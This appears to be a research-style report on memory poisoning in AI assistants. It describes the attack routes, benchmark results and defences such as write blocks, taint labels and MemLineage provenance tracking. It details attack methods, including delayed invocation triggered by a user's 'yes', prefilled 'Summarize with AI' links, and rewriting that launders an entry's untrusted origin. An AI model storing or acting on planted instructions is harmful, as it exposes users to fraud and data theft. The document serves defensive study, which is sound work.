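# Controlling what AI assistants write to memory: source labels, user confirmation and audit

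## What do AI assistants remember, and how does untrusted text get in?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on large language models, programs that compose a reply from the text they are given. That text, called the context, contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and any documents or web pages the assistant has opened. In an assistant without persistent memory, the context disappears at the end of each session (a single conversation or task). A larger context window lets a model take in more text during a session, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that nothing in the window carries over to the next session by itself.

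Persistent memory is information that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Usually, the software around the model stores text in a database or a file and copies some of it into the context of a later session, without changing the model itself. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March does not need to mention it again when asking for a recipe in June.

Assistants also read untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the system's operator wrote or vouched for. In a prompt injection, the assistant follows such text, or text in a prepared link, as if it were the user's instruction. Memory poisoning means getting a false or hostile entry into persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt unless the assistant has memory, in which case the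 effect can come after the original text has gone and the user has stopped paying attention. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, lists the threat in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. The research organisation MITRE lists it in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as the technique *Memory* (AML.T0080.000), under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*.

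### Four forms of storage

Saved memory keeps separate entries, usually short sentences about the user, in a list the user can open. The model writes an entry by calling a memory tool, a function that the product provides. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) classifies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants with this kind of memory.

Other systems use a second model, separate from the one that talks to the user, to write to memory. In Mem0, a memory system for AI applications, a manager model extracts facts from the conversation and adds, updates or deletes entries. It often runs after the exchange is over, so a safeguard that monitors the assistant's own tool calls would miss these changes.

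In chat-history memory, the software splits past conversations into chunks and searches them for passages close in meaning to the new message, rather than saving memories individually.

The last form is a knowledge base or instruction file, which holds documents, rules or working procedures. Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, rely heavily on these files and can give them more weight than a remark in a chat. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A user copied a software project and agreed to install a package it needed. Hostile content then reached the assistant's memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in its work. From there it could influence other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by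 removing user memories from the system prompt.

### From a shared document to a later payment

An employee planning a company trip might ask an assistant to summarise a shared travel document. Along with dates and hotels, the document contains a request for AI assistants to remember a particular supplier as the approved one.

The line may be harmless. If the company's travel coordinator wrote it and the purchasing department did approve the supplier, an entry in memory will save the employee from looking it up next time. But the supplier's marketing agency may have inserted it without that approval, in which case the assistant will put the supplier first whenever the employee asks for options. In the worst case, a fraudster controls the supplier's website and bank account, and receives the money when the employee tells the assistant weeks later to settle the travel invoices.

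The wording can be identical in all three cases, so a control that examines only the words cannot tell them apart. A control also has to establish who wrote the line and whether the user wanted it kept. How much a mistake matters depends on what the assistant can do with the entry later.

A memory write is any step that adds to or changes persistent memory, whether or not the user asked for it. It starts when the assistant loads the document alongside the employee's request, and the model receives both as one continuous text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to this step, because a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from.

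Next the model, or the separate manager, decides whether to save anything. The policy for this is often vague, such as saving whatever seems relevant. The decision can also come well after the assistant reads the text. In a hypothetical scenario from Microsoft, an assistant processes a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory.

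Assistants usually rewrite information when they store it. The line from the travel document may be saved as a statement that the user's approved supplier is a particular firm, which reads like something the employee said. Dash and colleagues find that systems typically have no check between the decision to save and the save itself, and no robust record of where an entry came from.

In a later session the system retrieves the entry, by search or by loading the whole memory at the start, and the model may act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues put the sequence in two formulas. With M for the memory and W for the writing mechanism, a session with input U leaves behind

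M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

the old memory plus whatever the system wrote. When the user returns with a new input U′, the reply is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)),

where R selects entries and G is the model that answers. An attack has to succeed at W, at R and at G. The attacker can improve the odds at R without any access to the memory: Pulipaka and colleagues rephrased their false entries to bring them closer in meaning to questions that a user would probably ask.

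### Routes into memory

Untrusted text most obviously gets in through documents, emails and web pages. It can also get in through tool results. When an assistant searches a calendar, runs a program or queries an outside service, the result comes back as text and may contain anything a third party put there. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for attacks on memory, also includes messages from other agents as a source.

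Untrusted text can also enter through a prefilled link, which is a web address that contains a prompt. Most major assistants accept these links, and one click puts the prompt in the user's input field. Separating the user's words from outside content does not help here, because the prompt arrives as if the user had written it. The same is true of a prompt that someone persuades the user to paste.

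When a user transfers stored entries from one assistant to another, known as memory import, a poisoned entry can move with the legitimate ones. The new assistant has never opened the travel document, so the imported sentence about the supplier may be the only information it has.

### Four write channels and what tests of them found

The route is how text reaches the assistant. Dash and colleagues also distinguish four write channels, based on what starts the save and what determines its content.

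- In an explicit instruction-executed write, the assistant meets a command to remember something and stores what the command specifies.
- In a system prompt-driven write, a standing policy tells the model to keep useful information, and the model judges for itself what qualifies.
- A compaction-driven write happens when a conversation grows too long or ends, and the system condenses it into a summary for storage.
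- In an experience-to-procedure write, an agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable set of steps.

The travel document could affect memory through more than one of these channels. Its line is worded as a request to remember, which suits the first channel. A plain statement that the company books through this supplier would suit the second, and it contains no command. Repeating the claim throughout the document would make it more likely to get through the third, because a summariser tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

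Dash and colleagues tested the channels with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents used their default configuration and ran GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, the researchers checked the memory for the attacker's entry or a paraphrase of it. They then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the entry affected the response. Their "attack success rate" measures only whether the entry was stored. The figure for affected responses counts only the cases in which storage had succeeded.

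| Attack in MPBench | Write channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
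| False fact that fits the saving policy | System prompt | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | System prompt | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Hostile step in a learned procedure | Experience to procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

How often an attack gets into memory is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Commands that waited for a routine "yes" were stored at similar rates on the two agents, but multiplying the two columns shows that about 9% of attempts affected a later session on OpenClaw, compared with about 70% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to retrieval. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes also saves more freely, which helps to explain why the false fact, which contained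 no command, succeeded much more often there. Both features make an agent more useful over long tasks, so restricting them would reduce that usefulness.

The figures come from one model. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers supplied the hostile text as a labelled block instead of letting the agent fetch it. MPBench leaves out prefilled links, because its attackers cannot write in the user's channel, and memory import, which is not among its seven task types.

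A determined attacker can achieve considerably higher success rates than MPBench's averages. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find a reusable template for planting entries, and the template succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 false entries designed to influence later actions. In the tests with a separate memory manager, a document planted an entry that then altered a conversation in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

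### Recommendation poisoning in the field

Companies are already trying this for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft described the practice, which its security researchers call AI recommendation poisoning. A website or email offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which is a link with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

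The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and counted over 50 distinct prompts (exactly 50 elsewhere in the same report) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software that generates such buttons is marketed to website owners as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, which partly explains the spread. Microsoft also published search queries that security teams can use to find the links.

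Microsoft counted prompts inside links. Its figures do not include how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an entry or how many answers changed as a result. The method can work, since an assistant saved a fictional website to its memories in a demonstration. But Microsoft also noted that the method's effectiveness differed between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot no longer occurred. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, overstates these findings by raising the number of companies to over 50 and treating the harm as realised because Microsoft had tracked attempts.

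Even text that reaches the model may not have the effect its writer wanted. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested wireless earbud recommendations with 40 retrieved documents, one of which contained an injected instruction to favour a brand. Across more than 4,500 trials on seven models, the instruction raised the brand's recommendation rate by 23 percentage points in GPT models but lowered it by 18 points in Claude Sonnet and by 46 in Claude Opus. The drop might not occur with stored memory, which the experiment didn't test, because a rewritten entry may no longer look like an injection. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a planted instruction changed the answer. Microsoft's study establishes that ordinary companies try to influence assistants with planted instructions, but how often they succeed is unknown.

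### Five requirements for a governed memory

Lin and colleagues propose five requirements for a memory system that its operators can audit and repair. Most of them work at the company MemTensor, and their survey covers memory systems that some of them developed, but the requirements do not depend on any one product.

1. Authorised writes: the system knows the source of every entry and has checked, before saving, that this source may write to memory. The travel document would not get in under the employee's name.
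2. Visible provenance: provenance is the record of where an entry came from and how the system produced it. An auditor can follow that record back through every summary and merger to the original write.
3. Scoped retrieval: a search returns only what the person or agent making it may see. The employee's supplier entry does not turn up in a colleague's session unless someone has authorised the sharing.
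4. Rollback: operators can restore memory to an earlier saved state. The restoration must respect later decisions, so an entry that the employee has since deleted does not come back with the old copy.
5. Verified forgetting: after a deletion, testers try to recover the content through direct and indirect questions, and they succeed no more often than a limit set in advance.

The first requirement concerns whether a write is permitted, not whether the entry is true. The travel coordinator may be allowed to save a supplier's name and still get it wrong, so Lin and colleagues call for a separate check of the facts, and of the permission to act, before the assistant uses an entry for an action such as paying an invoice. A memory that refuses every write would also meet the first requirement, because it would contain no unauthorised entries. An acceptable system must therefore also reach a minimum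 score on legitimate tasks that depend on memory. That minimum is fixed before testing and must be higher than the same assistant's score with its memory switched off.

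## Should saving stop once the assistant has read untrusted content?

The simplest way to keep the travel document's supplier line out of memory is to stop saving once the assistant has opened the document. The software around the model keeps a flag for each session, initially set to clean. The developer lists the tools that can bring in outside text, such as those that read the inbox or fetch a web page. When the assistant calls one of them, the software changes the flag to tainted, meaning that untrusted content has entered the session. It then skips every memory write until the session ends.

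The rule doesn't rely on a model to judge whether text looks hostile, so an attacker gains nothing by wording it carefully. But the rule also blocks useful text. Along with the fraudster's supplier and the marketing agency's client, it keeps out the supplier that the travel coordinator had cleared with purchasing, so the employee has to look that supplier up again for the next trip.

Stopping all saving also blocks what the employee says after opening the document. An employee who then mentions needing step-free access at the hotel will have to repeat it in the next session. The assistant could have saved it if they had mentioned it before opening the document.

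### Three other places to intervene

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares the write block with three other defences, which intervene at different stages, from the save to the later action. The write block appears as "No-untrusted-write" in the paper and "No-untrusted-tools" in the supplementary tables.

One alternative is to store only the user's messages and leave out the assistant's replies and the tool results. The line in the travel document stays out of memory, but the employee can still type that the firm is an approved supplier and the system will save it, even after the assistant has opened the document. The drawback is that the assistant's own work isn't saved, so it cannot recall a three-day itinerary it drew up the week before.

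This rule does not stop prefilled links or pasted text, which arrive as the user's own words. It also does not suit saved memory in which the model writes each entry itself, because hostile text can influence what the model passes to the memory tool. Das and colleagues therefore did not test it on that kind of memory.

Another option is to allow the save, label the entry as tainted and restrict what the assistant can do after retrieving it. The supplier line stays in memory, and the assistant can mention the firm when the employee plans the next trip. It cannot then send an email in that session, or pay the invoice if the developer has listed payments as an outgoing tool. The assistant can still use the coordinator's legitimate entry for planning, but it can also use the marketing agency's. The restriction doesn't cover the assistant's advice, so an employee who trusts the suggestion may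 still book with the firm by hand.

The last defence limits each stored item to 80 characters. Das and colleagues chose this limit because it was less than a fifth of the average length of the successful attack emails in a small sample. A longer instruction has to be cut short or split up, and the system may then retrieve the part about the topic without the part about what to do. A sentence that names an approved supplier fits easily, so the limit would not help the employee.

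Das and colleagues prove that the outgoing-tool block stops the attack they study. Let label(m) be the label on a memory entry m and state(s) the flag on a session s, each either clean or tainted. Their policy has four rules:

1. state(s) becomes tainted when the assistant calls a tool that reads outside content, or retrieves an entry with a tainted label.
2. Once tainted, state(s) stays tainted until the session ends.
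3. Any entry that the system writes during session s receives label(m) = state(s).
4. The software refuses every call to an outgoing tool while state(s) is tainted.

Under these rules, a hostile email cannot use memory to make the assistant send something out in a later session. If the assistant reads the email and then writes a memory entry in the same session, the entry is labeled tainted under rules 1 to 3. Retrieving that entry in a later session makes that session tainted too, and rule 4 lets the assistant send something out only when the session is clean.

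The proof holds however the model behaves, which makes it stronger than any test result, but it assumes that the labels are complete. It does not cover laundering, in which changing an entry, for example by summarizing it, hides its untrusted origin but keeps its effect. Das and colleagues also exclude covert leaks through the details an assistant passes to its tools.

### How the Trojan Hippo experiments worked

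Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant that could read, search, send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker sent it one email. When the user asked the assistant to read the inbox, part of that email could be saved to memory. The saved text was meant to make the assistant email the user's message to the attacker when the user later raised a sensitive topic: finance, health, law, tax or identity documents. The researchers counted a success only if all the personal details in that message reached the attacker.

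They tested four types of memory, one at a time. The explicit list was a form of saved memory that the assistant loaded in full at every turn. Mem0 supplied the ten stored facts closest to each new message. The retrieval store, a form of chat-history memory, supplied the eight closest chunks of 512 characters. The last type, which the paper calls context, kept the whole history in the model's context rather than in a separate store, and dropped the oldest text when space ran out.

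The researchers ran an automated search for attacks on each combination of topic, memory type and defence, because an attacker who knows about a defence can work around it and a fixed set of attacks would have made the defences look better than they are. In each round, one model generated eight variants of the email, the software tried them on a fresh copy of the assistant, and another model scored the results and suggested improvements. The search stopped at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. The simulated attacker knew the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory, but could not write to memory directly or alter the user's messages.

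The researchers then tested the best email from each search on four cases that the search had not used. With five topics, this gave 20 held-out cases for each combination of defence and memory type, which they ran with three random seeds. In the main comparison, 100 harmless sessions separated the hostile email from the sensitive question.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by the mean utility, both in per cent. Utility here is the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed when not under attack.

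| Model | Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Retrieval store | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Write block | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | User's messages only | not applicable | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80-character limit | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | not applicable |
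| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Outgoing-tool block | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 15 / 62 | 85 / 80 | 80 / 99 | 60 / 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | Write block | 0 / 51 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 72 | 0 / 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | User's messages only | not applicable | 0 / 69 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80-character limit | 0 / 53 | 0 / 76 | 15 / 88 | not applicable |
| GPT-5-mini | Outgoing-tool block | 0 / 40 | 0 / 54 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 58 |

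The write block stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemini and all of them on GPT-5-mini. The 80-character limit was much less effective, because the search found instructions short enough to fit. The limit made no difference to the explicit list on Gemini, where the attack success rate stayed at 85%. It is meant to disrupt retrieval, but an assistant with an explicit list loads the whole list at every turn instead of retrieving entries from it.

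### What a 5% success rate means

With 20 cases, a rate of 5% means one success. Under the write block on Gemini, the successes were one identity case with Mem0 and one finance case with the retrieval store. Each figure covers 60 runs, but these are the same 20 cases repeated with three seeds, and every rate in the results is a multiple of 5%. Treating the 20 cases as independent trials gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25% for one success and 0% to about 17% for none, so the difference between 0% and 5% is too small to rank one defence above another.

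The attack also succeeded in 5% of cases on Gemini when the assistant had no memory and no defence. Without memory, the assistant could not have carried the instruction across 100 sessions, so the instruction must have reached it another way. The assistant may have opened the hostile email again. This could also explain the two successes under the write block, which leaves nothing from the email session in memory.

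The success rates without a defence are also uncertain. Das and colleagues repeated the test 20 times on Gemini with the harmless sessions in a different order each time, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for the retrieval store and 33 for context. Session order could explain a gap of 10 or 15 points between two types of memory, but the fall from 85% or 100% to almost nothing is far too large for that. The researchers also tried the emails they had optimised for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5. The attacks succeeded in 70% of cases with the retrieval store, 35% with context, 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0.

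All these attacks were designed to send out private information by email. A false fact that only alters a recommendation would not trigger the outgoing-tool block. The write block applies regardless of the text's purpose, so it should keep out a false supplier just as well, provided the text arrives through a listed tool.

### What the write block costs

Das and colleagues measured utility on seven kinds of task. Some needed only memory, such as recalling a manager's name from an earlier session. Others combined memory with reading or sending email. With Gemini, the write block reduced the score to zero on two kinds: recalling something from a session in which the assistant had read the inbox, and writing a reply that used facts from such a session. Scores on the other five hardly changed, except that recall over a long history fell from 90% to 75% with Mem0.

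A mean hides this pattern. With the retrieval store on Gemini, the write block left one score at 95%, four at 100% and two at zero. The arithmetic mean is 71%, which looks like a moderate loss across the board. The researchers therefore also reported the harmonic mean, which for seven scores x₁ to x₇ is

7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇).

The harmonic mean approaches zero when any one score does, and it was zero for the write block on all four types of memory. When the retrieval store kept only the user's messages, six scores were 100% and the seventh was 25%, because the assistant could seldom recall its own earlier suggestions. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 89% and the harmonic mean is 70%.

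A harmonic mean of zero shows that at least one kind of task scored zero, but it doesn't show how many did or whether the defence was the cause. The context type scored zero on Gemini with no defence, because the oldest facts had dropped out of the context window. The scores for each kind of task are more useful to someone choosing a defence.

They also show something odd in the results for the outgoing-tool block. One task requires the assistant to read an email and send a reply that includes facts from an earlier session. As the paper describes it, the block should make this impossible, yet the scores did not fall for any type of memory. If the assistant had failed this task, as the policy implies, the mean for the retrieval store on Gemini would be 56% instead of 71%. The block may therefore reduce scores more than the table suggests.

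Even so, every defence in the table left the assistant much more useful than it was without memory, where the mean was 18% on Gemini and 14% on GPT-5-mini. All of them would therefore pass a test that requires only a better average than no memory. A test with a separate minimum for each kind of task would also detect a defence that does badly on one kind.

How much the lost tasks matter depends on what people use the assistant for. Das and colleagues drew up three user profiles that weight the seven tasks differently. Applying their weights to Gemini's scores with the retrieval store gives the write block a weighted score of about 91% and user-messages-only storage about 87% for someone who mainly wants facts recalled. For someone who mostly handles email, the write block scores 72% and user-messages-only storage about 90%. The researchers guessed the weights because there is no public data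 on how people use email assistants with memory.

An assistant that only chats would lose almost no usefulness if saving stopped after it read untrusted content. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested a rule that blocks turns from anyone but the user, running it three times on 750 turns of ordinary conversation. The rule never triggered, and it could not have, because the data has no field for the origin of a turn and the software treated every turn as the user's. Accuracy on one conversation still shifted by 9 points, purely from variation between runs, so small gaps in the Trojan Hippo utility figures, such as 54% against 51%, deserve little weight.

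If an assistant opens email or web pages in nearly every session, a write block rejects almost every save. In *MemPoison*'s test, rejecting every write stopped all the attacks, but the assistant answered correctly only 2.20% of the time when a task depended on a legitimate update.

The write block is therefore a sensible default for saves the assistant makes on its own initiative, particularly if the assistant can also send messages or spend money. It works poorly for a save the user has just asked for. The software in the Trojan Hippo tests skipped such a save silently, so the assistant could tell the employee that it would remember the step-free hotel when nothing had gone into memory. A product that uses the block should at least show a message when it refuses a save.

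### A block that lasts one turn

Blocking saves for a shorter time would be less restrictive, but it can go wrong, as it did with Google's Gemini. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described the problem in February 2025 in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on his blog Embrace the Red. Gemini generally refused to use certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data, and these seemed to include the tool that saves memories. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a case record of Rehberger's earlier work on Gemini, describes the restriction as applying to the conversation turn in which the untrusted data arrives.

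Rehberger's document led Gemini to include in its summary a request to save false personal details if the user gave a routine reply. When the user answered a harmless question in the next message, Gemini treated the answer as permission and saved the details, which were still stored in a later session. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. In the travel example, the document would only have to end with an offer of more hotel suggestions, and the assistant would save the supplier when the employee replied "yes".

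Google knew about delayed invocation. Rehberger recounts in Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini* that he found the technique when the product was still called Bard, and he had reported it more than a year before he reported the memory problem in December 2024. According to Techzine, Google responded to the earlier attacks by restricting Gemini's ability to display links, which attackers could use to get data out. It took no further steps against delayed invocation itself.

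Google rated the memory problem as low in both likelihood and impact. In a statement to Ars Technica, reproduced by Fudzilla, the company said that an attacker would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the planted instruction. It also said that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session and that the method did not scale. The ticket did not rule out a fix. Rehberger said he would update his post if one came, and the post contains no such update. Gemini already showed a notice with a link to the stored information whenever it saved something, so an attentive user could delete the entry.

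Google's view of the likelihood is hard to accept. People use assistants to summarise documents that others have sent them, and Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, points out that words such as "yes" and "sure" appear in nearly every conversation. Commands that waited for a routine "yes" also did well in MPBench. Hostile text can also reach the assistant without the user choosing to upload a document. Later research on Gemini assistants demonstrated 14 attack scenarios using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and one of its five categories was permanent memory poisoning (abstract in Schneier on Security, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, 2025). Google's point about impact is weaker for an assistant that can pay invoices than it was when memory mostly held personal details for use in conversation.

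### Extending the block to the session and beyond

A block lasting the whole session would have stopped the false save in Rehberger's demonstration, because the document's text was still in the conversation when the user replied. He recommends a similar rule, that every sensitive tool call should need the user's confirmation once untrusted data has entered the context.

The developer still has to decide what sets the flag. Rehberger uploaded his document to the chat, which might not have set a flag that responds only to tool calls. If a prefilled link's prompt tells the assistant to remember a company and then summarise its page, the save can happen before the assistant has opened anything, and so before the flag is set. A separate memory manager also needs access to the flag, or it will save what the assistant was blocked from saving.

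A session flag disappears when the session ends, which is safe only if nothing from the session is kept elsewhere. Nothing was kept in the Trojan Hippo tests, because they used one type of memory at a time and the write block covered all of it. An assistant that has both a list of saved memories and a searchable archive of past chats could skip the save but keep the transcript. If the employee asks about hotels in a new session a few weeks later, the search can bring back the passage about the supplier. The flag is not set in the new session, so the assistant can save the line as if it had never come from the document.

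To prevent this, the taint has to extend to everything derived from the untrusted text. Under the outgoing-tool block, retrieving a tainted entry taints the new session, and a write block could adopt the same rule. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry so that it persists across sessions, although rewriting makes it harder to keep labels accurate.

Spreading taint more widely also marks more content that was never suspect. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, says that labelling whole sessions is sound but unusable, because one excerpt from a web page taints everything the session produced and most of the memory becomes inaccessible. It proposes labelling each item according to the passages that support it. The supplier would then count as tainted, but the request for step-free access would not.

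That requires the software to trace each item to the passage it came from, and an attacker can write text that makes the source hard to identify. A line worded like something the employee said might get a clean label. *AgentKernel* openly accepts this risk and relies on a separate limit on what the agent may do, which still applies when a label is wrong.

*PerMIT* (2026) proposes saving untrusted text, including anything the user pastes, but preventing the model that plans the assistant's actions from reading it. If that model requests the entry, it receives only a reference with no content, which looks the same whether the entry is untrusted or does not exist. Once the system has shown the text to the user and the user has confirmed it, the system makes a trusted copy that the model can read and leaves the original unchanged. The assistant could then use the travel coordinator's supplier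 for the next trip if the employee confirmed it, but it could also use the fraudster's if the employee confirmed that one without noticing anything wrong.

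## What does a source label on a memory record and prevent?

A source label lets an assistant keep the supplier line from the travel document without later treating it as something the employee said. How much the label prevents depends on how accurately the software fills it in and whether any code enforces it.

### The fields of a useful label

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, recommends recording many details for each memory write, including the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, any transformation such as a summary, and the history of updates. Seven fields are enough to trace the supplier line and apply a rule to it later. The details here are invented.

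| Field | Label on the supplier entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The assistant, acting for the employee | Keeps the entry from passing as the employee's own statement |
| Channel | Explicit instruction in the document | Shows what started the save |
| Source | Shared travel document, version 4, last edited by an outside account | Leads back to the original wording |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:14 | Shows whether a later correction exists |
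| Session | Session 118, a request for a summary | Finds other entries saved in the same session |
| Trust level | External | Gives the software something to apply a rule to |
| Parent entries | Entry 52, the stored excerpt from the document | Connects the entry to what it was derived from |

The writer field alone would not help the employee, because the assistant writes the entry whether the line came from the travel coordinator, the marketing agency or the fraudster. The source field can distinguish these sources, but only if the document service has verified which account edited the paragraph, since anyone can type the coordinator's name into a document.

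Some designs make provenance compulsory. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of software agents, every derived entry must point to at least one original item, such as a command's output or a person's feedback. The system marks entries without enough provenance for review and does not use them while the provenance check is on. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) applies a similar rule to every factual claim a model extracts. *Eywa* (2026) stores the original text permanently and keeps the assistant's conclusions separate, so correcting the supplier's status would not overwrite the document's text.

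The vocabulary for these records comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for describing provenance. Its three basic categories are entities, activities and agents. The travel document and the memory entry are entities, summarising is an activity, and the assistant is an agent acting on the employee's behalf. The activity used the document and generated the entry, which was derived from the document. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to present-day AI agents, which earlier extensions did not cover.

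An activity can use something without its output being derived from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, an assistant may have the travel document in its context when it saves the employee's request for step-free access. Software can easily log that the document was there, but it is much harder to establish whether the document influenced the entry.

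### Writer, origin and truth

A detailed label can make an entry look more reliable than it is. The claims "the assistant wrote this", "this came from the travel document" and "purchasing approved this firm" each need separate evidence. A digital signature can show who wrote the entry, and a record of the entries it was derived from can show where it came from. Someone has to check with the purchasing department to confirm the approval.

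An entry can also include information that its source doesn't support. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a new job and a move to Boston. If the assistant stores that the user moved because of the job, both facts may be correct, but nothing in the conversation supports the causal link.

In one study, researchers compared 400 memory entries that models had written from long conversations with the passages each entry cited as its source. They then checked the entries against as many as 12 other passages from earlier in the same history. These passages supported nearly 60% of the entries that had looked unsupported from their citations alone, but 17% to 21% of all entries remained unsupported. These shares are estimates, because two models judged the support independently and a blinded adjudication settled their disagreements. When three models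 vetted the entries before storage, they accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones.

Incomplete citations are a reason not to let the model fill in its own source label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider an agent's own declared links the weakest form of provenance, because the agent may cite a passage it did not use or leave out one it did. The software around the model can instead list everything that was in the context when the model wrote the entry. Even a complete list would only show that the travel document calls the firm an approved supplier. The fraudster's version does too, so the list would not show whether the firm is actually approved.

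### How MemLineage passes distrust on

Ouyang and Hou designed *MemLineage* for cases where an assistant rewrites hostile text and saves the result as its own. The system combines signatures with lineage, the chain of earlier entries and sources from which an entry was derived. It works in six steps.

1. The software creates a record containing the text, writer, time, trust level and parent entries. It adds hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of the source data and of the model's context at that moment. Anyone who still has the travel document can use its hash to check that it is the version the assistant read.
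2. The writer signs the record. Each registered writer, such as the user, the assistant or a tool, has its own secret key. If someone later alters the text or the trust level, the signature no longer matches.
3. The software adds a fingerprint of the entry to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a deletion notice and leaves the original fingerprint in place.
4. The software links the new entry to each parent in a graph and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much that parent influenced the text.
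5. When the assistant retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and the log. It discards the entry if either check fails, and otherwise attaches the trust level.
6. Before a consequential action, meaning an act with effects outside the conversation such as a payment or a sent message, a gate checks the labels of the entries behind it. Depending on the policy, the gate can allow the action, refuse it, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the assistant try again, or replace a suspect detail with one from a trusted source.

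The trust levels are 0 (trusted), 1 (derived-trusted), 2 (derived-untrusted) and 3 (external). Web pages and third-party documents are external. Ouyang and Hou also describe a semi-trusted class for audited tools, but the record has no number for it. A company would have to decide which level to give a document from its own travel coordinator.

For an entry c with parents p, link weights w(p, c) and a threshold τ, the trust level is

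trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

A link counts as strong if its weight is above τ. An entry takes the highest level among its strongly linked parents, and a higher level means less trust. An entry connected to an external document by a chain of strong links therefore stays untrusted however many times the assistant has rewritten the text, because each parent in the chain has a level of at least 2 and passes that level to the next entry.

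The guarantee fails if a link is too weak, because the rule labels an entry trusted when it has no strong parent. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because the software does not assume an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that it is the most permissive result at the gate. An operator can reverse the default, but the gate would then stop more legitimate actions.

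The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This catches every parent that the software knows about, but it also marks harmless entries, as a session-wide flag does. A second language model could judge each parent's influence, but this would require another model call for every write, which would take far longer than the cryptography. In the researchers' measurements, writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.08. A third method reads the weights from the model's internal attention values, which most commercial models do not give access to. The paper reports no results for this method.

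### A threshold that loses the taint

Suppose the assistant turns the travel document into an entry about the supplier, condenses that entry into a list of company preferences, and later rewrites the list. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that sees less influence at each step. After K steps, the newest link has the weight

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

The newest link is also the weakest, so the taint reaches the latest entry only if τ is below w_K.

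| Steps from the document (K) | Weight of the newest link | Highest tested threshold that kept the taint |
|---|---|---|
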